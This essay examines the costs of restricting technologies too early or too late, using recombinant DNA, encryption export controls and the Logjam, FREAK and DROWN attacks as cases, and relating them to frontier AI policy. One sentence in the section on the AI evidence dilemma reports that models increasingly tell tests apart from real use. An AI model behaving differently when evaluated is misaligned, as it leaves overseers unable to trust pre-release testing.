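# The costs of restricting a technology too early or too late: historical cases and frontier AI

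## What does it mean to restrict a technology too early or too late?

Governments restrict technologies to prevent harm, but they often have to decide when to act before anyone knows how much harm a technology could cause. A restriction is a ban, moratorium, licensing requirement, export control or binding safety rule that limits the development, sale or use of a technology. A moratorium suspends an activity until someone has assessed its risks or written rules for it.

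There are well-known cases of restricting a technology early and of restricting one late. In 1974 leading biologists called a halt to some experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material joined together from different organisms) because they feared new diseases, which never came. The United States long controlled the export of strong encryption, the coding that keeps messages secret. By contrast, oil companies sold petrol containing lead for more than half a century after doctors first objected to it. Manufacturers kept making CFCs, the coolants and spray-can gases that destroy the ozone layer, for well over a decade after two chemists warned of the damage in 1974. Governments now face the same question of when to restrict frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building stronger ones.

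A regulator facing a new technology whose danger is unproven can restrict it or wait, and the danger may or may not turn out to be real, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrict** | Harm avoided. US regulators withheld approval of the sedative thalidomide in 1960–61, and the country escaped most of the birth defects that the drug caused elsewhere. | Benefits lost or postponed for nothing. Biologists suspended some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, and the feared epidemics never came. |
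| **Wait** | Harm that earlier action would have prevented. Leaded petrol stayed on sale for decades after the first warnings. | Benefits kept. Courts in 2008 declined to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that opponents feared would create dangerous black holes. It has run since without harm. |

The two outcomes in the top row are hard to tell apart. If regulators restrict something and no harm follows, there may have been no danger, or the restriction may have worked. Thalidomide is an easy case only because other countries sold the drug, which provided a comparison. With recombinant DNA, the evidence came later, as scientists relaxed the rules and kept working. Waiting to restrict a technology usually reveals whether it is dangerous, but if it is, people are harmed in the meantime.

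Encryption does not fit neatly into any of the four cells. Criminals and hostile states do use it, so the danger was at least partly real, and the dispute is over whether the controls did more harm than they prevented. It therefore helps to have separate terms for misjudging a danger and for getting the timing wrong.

A regulatory false positive occurs when regulators act on a suspected risk that later evidence shows, with high confidence, did not exist. A regulatory false negative occurs when early warnings are right but nobody takes preventive action. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) uses both terms in much the same way and counts leaded petrol among the false negatives. Most of the cases in that volume and its 2001 predecessor are false negatives, an imbalance the agency tried to correct in 2013 by reviewing 88 alleged false positives. The high-confidence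 requirement excludes risks that have been neither proved nor disproved, such as brain tumours from mobile phones, which the 2013 volume lists among its emerging issues.

The other two terms concern cost. A restriction is premature if regulators impose it before there is good evidence of danger and its cost turns out to exceed the harm it prevented. A restriction is delayed if it comes well after credible warnings, when earlier action would have prevented harm worth more than it cost. Even when the danger is real, a restriction can be premature if it does little to reduce that danger and a lot of damage elsewhere. The European Environment Agency argues that careful precaution can stimulate innovation even when the risk turns out to be imaginary, so a false positive may cost nothing on balance.

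The counterfactual cost of restricting a technology too early or too late is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the restriction had come at another time. Suppose a product does $10 million of harm a year and a substitute would cost an extra $2 million a year. Restricting the product 15 years late then costs 15 × (10 − 2) = $120 million, rather than the full $150 million of harm. Similarly, a two-year moratorium on a product worth $10 million a year costs about $20 million if the product then arrives unchanged, which is far less than the product's whole value. The moratorium costs less if the developers would have held back anyway, and more if they abandon the product.

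In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that the chilling effect of regulation on research cannot be measured, since "one cannot count the innovations that were never pursued". They think people underweight such costs because they are diffuse and slow to appear, while the harms of a dangerous technology are vivid. This is a fair warning about any tally of early restrictions, but people can underweight a technology's harms for the same reason. The damage from leaded petrol, for example, appeared slowly and was spread thinly over whole populations.

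### Hindsight and foresight

A restriction that proved unnecessary may still have been reasonable, given what people knew when they imposed it. People arguing about precaution often conclude that a restriction was unreasonable because it proved unnecessary.

A little arithmetic shows how far apart the answers can be. Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real, *H* the harm if it is, and *C* the cost of restricting. If the restriction would prevent all of the harm, and if the only choice is to restrict now or never, then restricting is worth it on average when

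*p* × *H* > *C*.

If a technology has a one-in-ten chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and a restriction that would prevent the harm costs $50 million, the restriction is worthwhile because the expected harm is $100 million. Nine times out of ten, though, it will turn out to have been unnecessary. A government that faced ten such choices and restricted every time would expect to spend $500 million, prevent $1 billion of harm, and impose nine unnecessary restrictions that critics could cite. A long list of unnecessary restrictions is therefore weak evidence of bad judgement unless one also knows what the restrictions cost and what odds the regulators faced.

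The same logic applies to waiting. If a regulator ignores a serious warning and no harm follows, the regulator was lucky. Harm may still follow even when there were good reasons to wait.

The formula's obvious weakness is that a large enough *H* will justify almost anything. Sarma and colleagues complain that a defender of any extra AI safety measure can always point to some unlikely catastrophe. Regulators therefore need a standard for how good the evidence must be before the calculation is worth doing. The European Environment Agency proposes "reasonable grounds for concern", and advises governments to act at that point instead of falling into "paralysis by analysis". This is the right kind of test because a regulator can apply it when making the decision, but it doesn't specify how much evidence makes a concern reasonable.

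What people know also depends on who has been doing the research. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling describe the "Kehoe" problem, named after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. A regulator who relied on that threshold was acting on the best available science. So a fair judgement of foresight has to consider both what officials knew and whether they could have learned more by doing or funding more research.

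The terms "premature" and "delayed" each combine the two kinds of judgement. They refer to the evidence at the time, but they also depend on a comparison of costs that nobody can complete until later. Calling a restriction premature therefore means that it turned out badly, not necessarily that it was foolish.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made the classic argument against waiting for the evidence in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012), and that by the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive and slow.

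Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that to avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and must be able to change it. Early on they lack the knowledge, and by the time they have it, they have lost the ability to change the technology. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the problems, but other technologies had grown up around the car, so changing one meant changing many. Collingridge called this entrenchment.

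Because Collingridge thought prediction hopeless, he favoured corrigibility, which meant choosing technologies and policies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and fix cheaply. In practice, as Genus and Stirling explain, this means being wary of projects with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. He also thought competition between firms or countries makes correction harder, because competitors race along one path and stop looking at alternatives.

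Croy has a good objection. Corrigibility costs money, and somebody has to decide how much to spend on it. But if nobody can predict anything about a new technology, nobody can say how bad its mistakes will be or how much to spend on being able to correct them. The advice to keep technologies corrigible works only if some prediction is possible, and Croy thinks it usually is. Forecasting the effects of the electric car in 1990 was much easier than forecasting those of the car in 1908. Most technologies allow partial knowledge and partial control, and the useful work is finding out how much of each there is.

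Leaded petrol suggests another limit to the dilemma. It went on sale in 1923, and public health experts were objecting openly by 1925, when the industry was still small and restricting it would have cost little. Some delays have more to do with whose warnings are believed than with a lack of foresight.

### The evidence dilemma and frontier AI

The best-known version of this problem for AI is the "evidence dilemma". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, uses the term for having to decide what to do about a new technology while there is still little scientific evidence about its benefits and dangers. Acting early may produce ineffective or unnecessary rules, but waiting may allow serious harm to occur without safeguards.

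It resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but Collingridge worried mainly that a technology would become hard to control while the evidence built up, whereas Bengio and colleagues worry that the evidence will not keep up with the technology. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Developers also keep much of what they know private, including details of their training data and the results of internal tests. If a regulator waited two years for good evidence about a model, the model could be obsolete by then.

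The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary". The 2026 edition also warns that they might be harmful, and that acting too early can entrench interventions that do not work, just as technologies can become entrenched. The 2025 edition warned more strongly about waiting, which it said could make mitigation impossible if capabilities advanced suddenly. It also mentioned two ways to ease the dilemma. Some safety frameworks tie specific measures to new evidence of risk, and others require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. If evidence is lacking, the developer can proceed under the first approach but not the second.

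*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper on artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work), proposes a middle course. It accepts that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, but still rejects a policy of "observe and mitigate" for severe harms. It recommends preparing for some risks now and deferring others until there is evidence about the capabilities that would make them dangerous. This seems sensible, but it depends on the paper's view that AI does not usually advance in large jumps when its inputs grow steadily. If that view is wrong, the evidence about a deferred risk could appear at the same time as the harm.

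By late 2026 the argument is about whether to slow frontier AI down at all. Some people want to pause the building of stronger models. Others favour pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities to gain time for safety work, without stopping it permanently. Opponents reject both. Both sides agree that AI moves much faster than government. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models took only four years to go from struggling with a single line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies. People who want restrictions soon conclude that a government which waits for proof will then lose more years drafting the law. Dickinson and Frazier (2025) draw the opposite lesson in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*. They think lawmakers are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting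 too long, because they will get the details of a fast-moving technology wrong and the resulting statutes will be hard to remove. One of their examples is a rule that applies only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which lawmakers intend for a few giants but which covers ordinary products within a few years.

In the broad sense, a dual-use technology is any technology with both valuable and harmful uses or effects. Leaded petrol and CFCs fit this definition, although they are not dual-use in the military sense, as encryption and recombinant DNA are. They did harm as a by-product when drivers and refrigerator owners used them as intended. Much of the concern about AI is also about harm that doesn't depend on misuse. Of the three groups of risk that Bengio and colleagues describe, only malicious use requires someone to intend harm. The other two are malfunctions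 and systemic risks, such as the loss of jobs.

Unlike AI, the two products also have a complete record of warnings, delay, bans and recovery, so researchers can estimate how much harm the delay caused. The comparison is weakest for deliberate misuse, since a government that bans a fuel additive does not have to worry about an adversary who wants the additive because it is harmful.

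## What did the recombinant DNA moratorium and the rules after it cost?

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a gene out of one organism, join it to DNA from another and put the result into a bacterium, which copied the new gene each time it divided. They usually put the gene in on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria can take up. Researchers could now make large quantities of a single gene for study, and they hoped to use bacteria to make proteins such as insulin.

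Researchers used the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to give it genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, called Berg to object, and Berg dropped the plan. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer simplified the technique enough for almost any biology laboratory to use it, and the worry spread. Scientists feared that harmless microbes might become resistant to antibiotics, make dangerous toxins or cause cancer, as Berg and Singer (1995) recall in *The recombinant DNA controversy*. Nobody had evidence that this would happen, but nobody could rule it out.

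### The moratorium and the rules

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids. They also urged caution with animal DNA in general, but did not ask anyone to stop using it. No law backed the request, yet scientists seem to have followed it. Cook-Deegan found no known violation in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission.

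The moratorium ended on 27 February 1975, after seven months. About 150 scientists meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California agreed to resume work under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments, though a few experiments remained off limits. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that only four or five people voted against the final statement. Among them were Cohen and James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA. Both had signed the 1974 letter.

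The rules lasted much longer than the moratorium. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research in the United States, immediately adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules and issued its own guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines combined physical and biological containment, as the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes. Physical containment ranged from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria. At the middle level, EK2, only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. Researchers who ignored the guidelines risked losing their NIH grants. Companies, which had no such grants to lose, generally followed the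 guidelines too.

Some local governments went further. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on a laboratory that Harvard wanted to build and voted for a three-month ban on recombinant DNA experiments. The ban lasted about seven months, until the city wrote the NIH guidelines into local law in early 1977. Members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research by 1978, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a magazine history of the affair, but none became law.

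NIH did not relax its rules substantially until the end of 1978. It then revised them about every three months, and in January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. By about 1982, little was left of the rules beyond some oversight by local institutions. By 1995, scientists had carried out millions of recombinant DNA experiments, and Berg and Singer reported no documented hazard to public health. The feared danger from ordinary laboratory work is therefore one of the clearest examples of a regulatory false positive.

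### How much time did the research lose?

The bioethicist LeRoy Walters estimates that the moratorium and the rules together delayed the research by two or three years at most. His estimate appears in the foreword to a memoir of the controversy by Donald Fredrickson, who became director of NIH in 1975 and had to run the new system. Walters gives no calculation, and his estimate may be too low because he served three terms on NIH's advisory committee for recombinant DNA and admires its work.

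The delay is very hard to measure properly. Unlike in the thalidomide case, there is no unrestricted country for comparison, because other industrial countries adopted similar guidelines and relaxed them at roughly the same time.

A rough check suggests that two or three years is an upper limit on the time lost. The strict period ran from July 1974 to the end of 1978, about 53 months. To lose two or three years in that time, the field would have had to move at roughly a third to a little over half of its normal speed. Yet in those years researchers cloned the first mammalian gene and made the first human hormones in bacteria, and by early 1978 Berg could point to more than 250 studies using the technique. Work on tumour viruses and human genes faced the strictest containment and probably lost more time than the average.

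The moratorium can't have caused much of the delay, whatever its total length. It lasted only seven months and covered just two types of experiment. If the research did lose two years, the rules that followed must account for at least 17 of those 24 months.

The effect of the lost time depends on whether the field caught up. If every later product of biotechnology arrived two years late, the world lost two years of benefits from a large industry. The loss was much smaller if other obstacles would have held the products up anyway. Berg and Singer say that useful products took longer than scientists had predicted at Asilomar because genes turned out to be harder to manipulate than expected, which suggests a smaller loss, at least for the early products.

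The controversy also took time from the people best placed to do the research. Fredrickson estimated that recombinant DNA took at least half his working time from 1976 to 1978, and Berg spent much of the period travelling to city councils and hearings instead of working in the laboratory. Charles Thomas, a Harvard biologist, had his grants for recombinant DNA research frozen for five months over a missing document before investigators concluded that he had not broken the guidelines.

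### The race to make insulin

Several teams were racing to make insulin in bacteria while the rules were at their strictest, and their experiences show how the delays arose.

Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) wanted to clone the rat insulin gene. At the start of 1977, NIH had certified only two plasmids for use with mammalian DNA, and William Rutter, who headed one of the laboratories, later said his colleagues had put off their work while waiting for a better one. In mid-January, NIH's advisory committee approved a new plasmid, pBR322, but the director still had to certify it. Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher who had been in the country for six months, apparently did not understand the difference between approval and certification and went ahead. By early March he had cloned the gene, the first mammalian gene anyone had cloned.

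Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March because the plasmid, pBR322, was still uncertified. NIH certified a different plasmid, pMB9, on 18 April. Ullrich used it to clone the gene again, and UCSF announced the result on 23 May. NIH certified pBR322 on 7 July, after tests showed it was among the safest available. According to Cook-Deegan, pMB9 was technically inferior to pBR322 and less safe.

On these dates, redoing the work took less than three months, not counting the time the team had already spent waiting for a plasmid. The date of the second cloning is also open to doubt. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) mentions a later suspicion that the team had not performed the published experiment as described, because it finished only three weeks after NIH certified pMB9. If so, a full repeat would have taken longer than the dates suggest.

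Human genes were more difficult to work with because the guidelines required a P4 laboratory, and very few existed. Walter Gilbert of Harvard took a team to one at Porton Down, the British germ warfare establishment. In an interview for the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, he recalls flying over with "a laboratory in a kit", showering on the way in and out, and working for a month to make human insulin in bacteria without success. This is good evidence that the rules made each attempt take more time and effort, since a team that failed in its own laboratory could have tried again the following week. It is weaker evidence that the rules made Gilbert lose the race, because cloning experiments fail for many reasons and he does not say that the conditions at Porton Down caused this failure.

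Boyer, who had co-founded the company Genentech in 1976, did not want to work in a P4 laboratory, so he turned to synthetic DNA. The strictest rules existed because DNA taken from animals might carry unknown and dangerous fragments, such as dormant viruses, which a gene built from scratch by chemists could not contain. In February 1977 Boyer arranged for Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, specialists in synthetic DNA at the City of Hope hospital in California, to make an artificial insulin gene. Riggs later said that the recombinant DNA controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". The team first tried the method on a smaller hormone, somatostatin, and succeeded by December 1977. In September 1978 Genentech announced that it had made human insulin in bacteria, and US regulators approved the drug in 1982.

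The rules did not stop Genentech from making human insulin, but they changed how it was made and probably who made it first. Genentech needed only 19 months from hiring the chemists to announcing the result, and the patents on synthetic genes became fundamental to the new industry. Nobody knows whether Gilbert, the UCSF team or another group would have finished sooner if they had been free to work with natural human genes in their own laboratories from 1975.

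The rules account for little of the four years between the announcement and the approval, since NIH was relaxing them for most of that time. Fredrickson even believed that NIH's committee had prevented delays by reviewing companies' production plans before the drug regulators were ready to. Diabetics could already get insulin from animals, so any delay to the human version harmed them much less than delaying the only treatment for a disease would have harmed its patients.

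### How the rules slowed learning

The rules also made it harder to find out whether they were needed. Fredrickson writes in the memoir that they "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". To learn whether bacteria carrying foreign genes were dangerous, researchers had to make and test them, but the rules most tightly restricted the experiments that looked most dangerous. At Asilomar, for example, the working group on DNA from higher organisms put all "shotgun" experiments in its highest hazard class. In a shotgun experiment, researchers insert random pieces of an organism's entire DNA into bacteria. These experiments were a good way to discover what foreign genes do in a bacterium, but they now required one of the scarce high-containment laboratories.

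The polyoma experiment was the most direct test of the feared danger. Polyoma is a virus that infects mice and can give them tumours. If splicing viral genes into bacteria could spread cancer, mice exposed to spliced polyoma DNA ought to become infected. In one part of the experiment, published in *Science* in March 1979, Chan and colleagues inserted polyoma DNA into a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. They made one version with a single copy of the polyoma DNA and one with two copies joined together. They tested both on mouse cells and on live mice, giving the material to some mice by injection and to others by mouth.

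The version with a single copy caused no infections. The version with two copies could infect mice by injection, probably because two adjacent copies can recombine into one complete virus, but it was at least ten million times less infectious than polyoma itself. No mice given the material by mouth became infected. Splicing the virus into bacterial DNA had therefore made it far less dangerous than the natural virus, which laboratories already handled.

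The experiment covered only one virus in one species and did not test toxins or antibiotic resistance. It did address the fear that had started the controversy, that gut bacteria might pass on a tumour virus. But it was close to the second type of experiment that Berg and colleagues had asked scientists to put off in their 1974 letter. The results appeared in print more than four and a half years after that letter and about three months after NIH's first major relaxation of its rules.

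By Fredrickson's account, scientists at a 1977 conference in Falmouth had already concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut pathogen. NIH still took at least another year to relax the guidelines. Walters thinks the main fault of the 1976 guidelines was the lack of a clear procedure for revising them, more than their initial strictness. Anyone who proposed a change could seem to be trying to break the rules. Members of Congress were also threatening to create a new regulatory agency, which gave NIH another reason to move slowly. By the beginning of 1979 Maxine Singer, one of the first scientists to call for caution, was complaining that the advisory committee was starting to resemble a "ponderous" regulator.

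This suggests that much of the loss was avoidable. NIH could have started with the same strict rules, funded risk experiments immediately, and set dates for reconsidering each category. The experiments shown to be harmless earliest would then have been delayed the least. Berg and Singer praise the guidelines for allowing "timely relaxation" as knowledge grew, which fairly describes the years after 1978 but not the two and a half years before.

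### Did caution prevent something worse?

The disagreement over recombinant DNA was mostly about how likely the danger was. Watson turned against the moratorium within months. He called it "a silly emotional response" and later a "tactical mistake", and compared it to the rush to build fallout shelters for a nuclear war that never came. Yet at an earlier meeting on tumour viruses, in January 1973, when a colleague suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable for progress against cancer, Watson objected that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the research.

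The precautions could not have prevented a danger that wasn't real, but they might still have been good insurance if they would have worked against a real one. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study of the affair as a precedent for reducing other risks, is unsure whether they would have worked. The weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than their designers believed. Grace also points out that halving the chance of an escape helps a great deal if the escaped organism causes stomach aches. But if organisms escape about once a month and the first serious one would devastate civilisation, halving the chance delays the disaster by only about a month. The clearest benefit was a side effect. Many of the new gene researchers had trained in other fields and handled microbes carelessly, and the rules made them learn basic laboratory safety.

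Berg and Singer claim two larger benefits: by acting first, scientists avoided restrictive national legislation and gained from having been open with the public. Both helped to organise Asilomar, so they are not neutral witnesses.

Congress passed no law, but the scientists' caution had helped create the threat of one, because most of the public first heard about the danger from newspaper reports of Asilomar. Cook-Deegan lists several reasons why the bills lost momentum: NIH's committee was running and had added members who were not scientists, evidence of safety was growing, the first successes in cloning had drawn attention to the benefits, and scientists lobbied hard against the bills. The committee existed because Berg and colleagues had asked for one in 1974, so their caution deserves some of the credit. The other reasons would have counted against legislation even without it.

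Luck mattered too. The UCSF team's breach of the guidelines did not become public until the end of September 1977. Cook-Deegan thinks the outcome might have been different if it had come out that spring, when Congress was considering stricter controls.

Nobody can know whether Congress would have acted if the scientists had kept quiet. Somebody else would probably have raised the alarm, since activist scientists in Boston had been warning about genetic engineering since 1969. Researchers accused of hiding a danger would have been in a weaker position than researchers who had announced it. If the alternative was a statute that fixed the 1976 rules in place, the guidelines may have prevented more delay than they caused, because NIH could loosen them without waiting for Congress. I would not give this benefit much weight, though, because it depends entirely on a law that might never have passed.

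The claim about public trust is weaker. In *Taking responsibility*, an essay for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, Hurlbut (2025) argues that scientific self-regulation won public acquiescence in the short run but ultimately "engendered reactive distrust". Yi's history gives some possible reasons for that distrust. Asilomar's organisers kept the ethics of human genetic engineering off the agenda, and considered inviting a prominent critic but did not. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on the technique on behalf of two scientists who had signed the letter calling for the moratorium. At UCSF, the insulin team carried on for weeks after learning that its plasmid was uncertified. These events don't measure public trust in scientists, but they make it hard to credit Asilomar with a lasting gain in trust. Berg and Singer themselves regret that the early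 focus on the technique led regulators to treat genetically modified plants more strictly than conventionally bred ones.

Cambridge may be a better example of rules that built confidence. After the council imposed its ban, a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist, visited laboratories and heard more than 100 hours of testimony before recommending that the research go ahead under local rules. In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler argues that many such communities, as well as the scientists at Asilomar, decided how recombinant DNA would affect society. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* reports Scheffler's finding that the local rules also helped the industry grow, because lenders and property developers wanted to know that a laboratory would be allowed to operate before they paid for it. Firms might well have settled near Harvard and MIT anyway,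 but the rules evidently did not drive the industry away, since the city that had banned the research in 1976 became one of the main centres of American biotechnology.

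## What did early controls on encryption cost, and what did they achieve?

The US controls on encryption left more behind than the recombinant DNA rules, of which little remained a few years after NIH began to relax them. In 2015, fifteen years after the government lifted most of the encryption controls, researchers found that attackers could use remnants of them to break into connections to millions of web servers.

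Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. On a computer, the key is a string of bits (ones and zeros), and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are about a trillion possible 40-bit keys, but in January 1997 it took only 3.5 hours to find the right one by trial and error. At the same speed, a 56-bit key would take about 26 years, and a 128-bit key would take far longer than the age of the universe.

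Those figures apply to secret keys, which the sender and receiver share. A shopper and an online shop don't start with a shared key, so their computers first use a public-key method to agree on one. Public keys have to be longer because attackers can use mathematical shortcuts instead of trying every possibility. A 512-bit public key is therefore weak, even though a 128-bit secret key is strong.

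### How the controls worked

The US government treated encryption as a munition. Companies needed a State Department licence to export almost any encryption product (Congressional Research Service, *Encryption Export Controls*, 2001). The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on the decisions. By the early 1990s the government generally allowed exports with 40-bit keys. Banks and the foreign subsidiaries of US companies could get stronger encryption.

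Americans could use any encryption they liked within the United States, but the export limit also weakened what they could buy, because most companies didn't want to make a separate version for other countries. When software did come in two strengths, the weaker version was called "export-grade". SSL and its successor TLS, the protocols that protect web connections, included export-grade modes with 40-bit secret keys and 512-bit public keys.

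In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed another way to keep access to messages. The Clipper chip would strongly encrypt telephone calls, but two government agencies would each hold part of a spare key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both parts. The government adopted the chip for its own sensitive calls and hoped industry would follow. Industry objected, above all to the government holding the keys. In July 1994 the administration agreed to work on a voluntary system in which private companies would hold them, an arrangement it later called key recovery. A group of cryptographers warned that spare keys would give intruders another way to get at people's data.

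The administration then offered easier exports to companies that would build key recovery into their products. It gave up most of this policy over the next three years.

| Date | What companies could export |
|---|---|
| Before December 1996 | 40-bit keys, with some exceptions |
| December 1996 | 56-bit keys, if the company agreed to develop key recovery within two years; keys of any length with key recovery |
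| May 1997 | Keys of any length in products designed for financial transactions |
| September 1998 | 56-bit keys without key recovery; longer keys for insurers, health-care companies and online merchants, among others |
| January 2000 | Keys of any length for non-government customers |

In 2000, companies still had to submit products for a technical review and could not sell them to seven countries that the United States considered sponsors of terrorism. But the 40-bit limit and the pressure to adopt key recovery were gone.

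### How much did companies lose?

The best-known estimates came from opponents of the controls and a think tank. The Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of chief executives of US computer companies, put the loss at $60 billion by 2000. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated that the economy would lose $35–96 billion by 2002. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001) lists the components of the institute's figure: lost sales of encryption products, slower growth in industries that depended on encryption, savings from using the internet that businesses would miss, and indirect effects on the rest of the economy.

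Both figures were forecasts that assumed the policy would stay the same, but it changed. If the institute's losses had been spread evenly from 1998 to 2002, only about two-fifths of them, or $14–38 billion, would have come before the rules of January 2000. The true share was probably smaller, because the internet economy was growing and the government had already relaxed the rules for banks and online merchants, the customers for whom weak encryption would have cost the most.

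A more basic problem is that lost sales overstate the loss to the economy. Elwell (2000), in *Export Controls*, an analysis written for Congress, points out that when a company loses an export order, its workers and equipment make something else, usually a little less valuable, and the country loses only the difference. Some of the controlled goods also become cheaper at home, which benefits domestic buyers. From studies of other trade restrictions, Elwell guesses that the loss to the economy is 5–35% of lost export sales, and probably near the middle of that range.

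If the whole $60 billion forecast by the industry consisted of lost export sales, the economic loss would be $3–21 billion. Even that may be too high. Elwell cites a 1995 study which found that all US export controls together, including those on machine tools and powerful computers, most likely cost $21–27 billion in sales, less than half the industry's forecast for encryption alone. Elwell expected the main bills to free encryption exports to have only a modest effect on the national economy.

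However, Elwell's percentages may be too low for software. An extra copy of a program costs almost nothing to make, so a lost foreign sale frees few workers or machines for other uses, and most of the price is lost. Software companies also need large markets to pay for research. Elwell is sceptical of this kind of long-run loss because US income per person had grown at a steady 1.8% a year for 125 years under very different trade policies. That argument is reasonable for the whole economy, but it does not rule out lasting harm to a small industry.

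A loss of a few billion dollars seems more plausible than $60 billion, but nobody measured the actual loss. These estimates also leave out the harm to people who used the weakened products.

### The Logjam attack

The Logjam attack is the clearest example of harm that outlasted the controls. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) showed how an attacker could force a modern browser and server to use export-grade keys that neither would normally have chosen.

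The attack is on Diffie-Hellman, a common method for agreeing on a secret key. The browser and server start with a prime number, say 11, and a base, say 2, both public. The browser picks a secret number, 3, and sends 2³ = 8. The server picks 4 and sends 5, the remainder after dividing 2⁴ = 16 by 11. The browser then raises 5 to the power of 3, and the server raises 8 to the power of 4. When they divide by 11, both get a remainder of 4, which is their shared key. An eavesdropper sees 11, 2, 8 and 5, but needs one of the secret numbers to find the key. Finding one is easy with a prime as small as 11 and extremely hard with a long enough prime, but a 512-bit prime, which has about 155 digits, is too short.

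The attacker has to sit between the browser and the server, for example by controlling a wireless network. The attack then has four steps:

1. The browser sends a list of the encryption methods it supports. The attacker replaces it with a request for export-grade Diffie-Hellman.
2. The server agrees and sends back a 512-bit prime and its half of the exchange, with a digital signature to prove that they are genuine. Because of a flaw in TLS, the signature does not cover the name of the chosen method.
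3. The attacker changes the name back to ordinary Diffie-Hellman and passes on the signed numbers. The browser finds a valid signature and carries on. In early 2015 most popular browsers accepted primes as short as 512 bits.
4. The attacker works out the server's secret number, calculates the shared key and impersonates the server. From then on the attacker can read and change everything that passes between the two.

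The last step has to finish before the browser times out, so Adrian and colleagues did most of the work in advance. The best known method for finding the secret number has four stages, and the first three depend only on the prime. The team spent seven days on those three stages for each prime, using thousands of processor cores for part of the time. After that, breaking an individual connection took a median of 70 seconds. Some browsers would have timed out by then, but the team could keep a Firefox connection open indefinitely by sending harmless warnings. Some browsers also sent their first data, often including passwords, before the exchange was complete, so an attacker could record it and decrypt it later.

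A week's work on one prime could expose many servers because they often shared primes. Creating good primes is a nuisance, and programmers had assumed that sharing them was safe. When Adrian and colleagues scanned the million most popular web domains in March 2015, 8.4% still accepted export-grade Diffie-Hellman. Of these, 82% used the same prime, so a single week of computing exposed about 7% of the top million sites. A second week of computing, on the next most common prime, raised that to nearly 8%. Among mail servers offering encrypted delivery, the vulnerable share was higher, at 14.8%.

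The most common prime came with Apache, a popular web server program. Apache's developers added it in 2005, five years after the government had lifted the limit. Programmers kept export-grade modes so that new software would work with old software, and most people thought this was harmless because modern browsers never requested those modes.

### FREAK, DROWN and the size of the damage

Two similar attacks exploited the other kinds of export-grade encryption. FREAK, announced in March 2015, used bugs in browsers to force connections to use 512-bit keys for RSA, another public-key method. Breaking each key took several hours of computing, but an attacker could reuse a broken key until the server replaced it, typically when it restarted. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) found that 36.7% of web servers with certificates that browsers trusted were at risk, along with 9.6% of the top million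 domains. The cryptographer Matthew Green noted in *Attack of the week* (2015) that the vulnerable sites included those of the White House, the FBI's tip line and the NSA.

DROWN followed in March 2016. It exploited servers that still supported SSLv2, a protocol from the 1990s, and let an attacker use the old protocol to decrypt connections made with a newer one. An attacker who had recorded about 1,000 connections could send 40,000 probes to the server and decrypt one of the connections in under eight hours, for $440 of rented computing. The probes worked partly because SSLv2 had a 40-bit export mode, which made it practical to try every key. According to *DROWN*, 33% of servers offering encrypted web connections were vulnerable.

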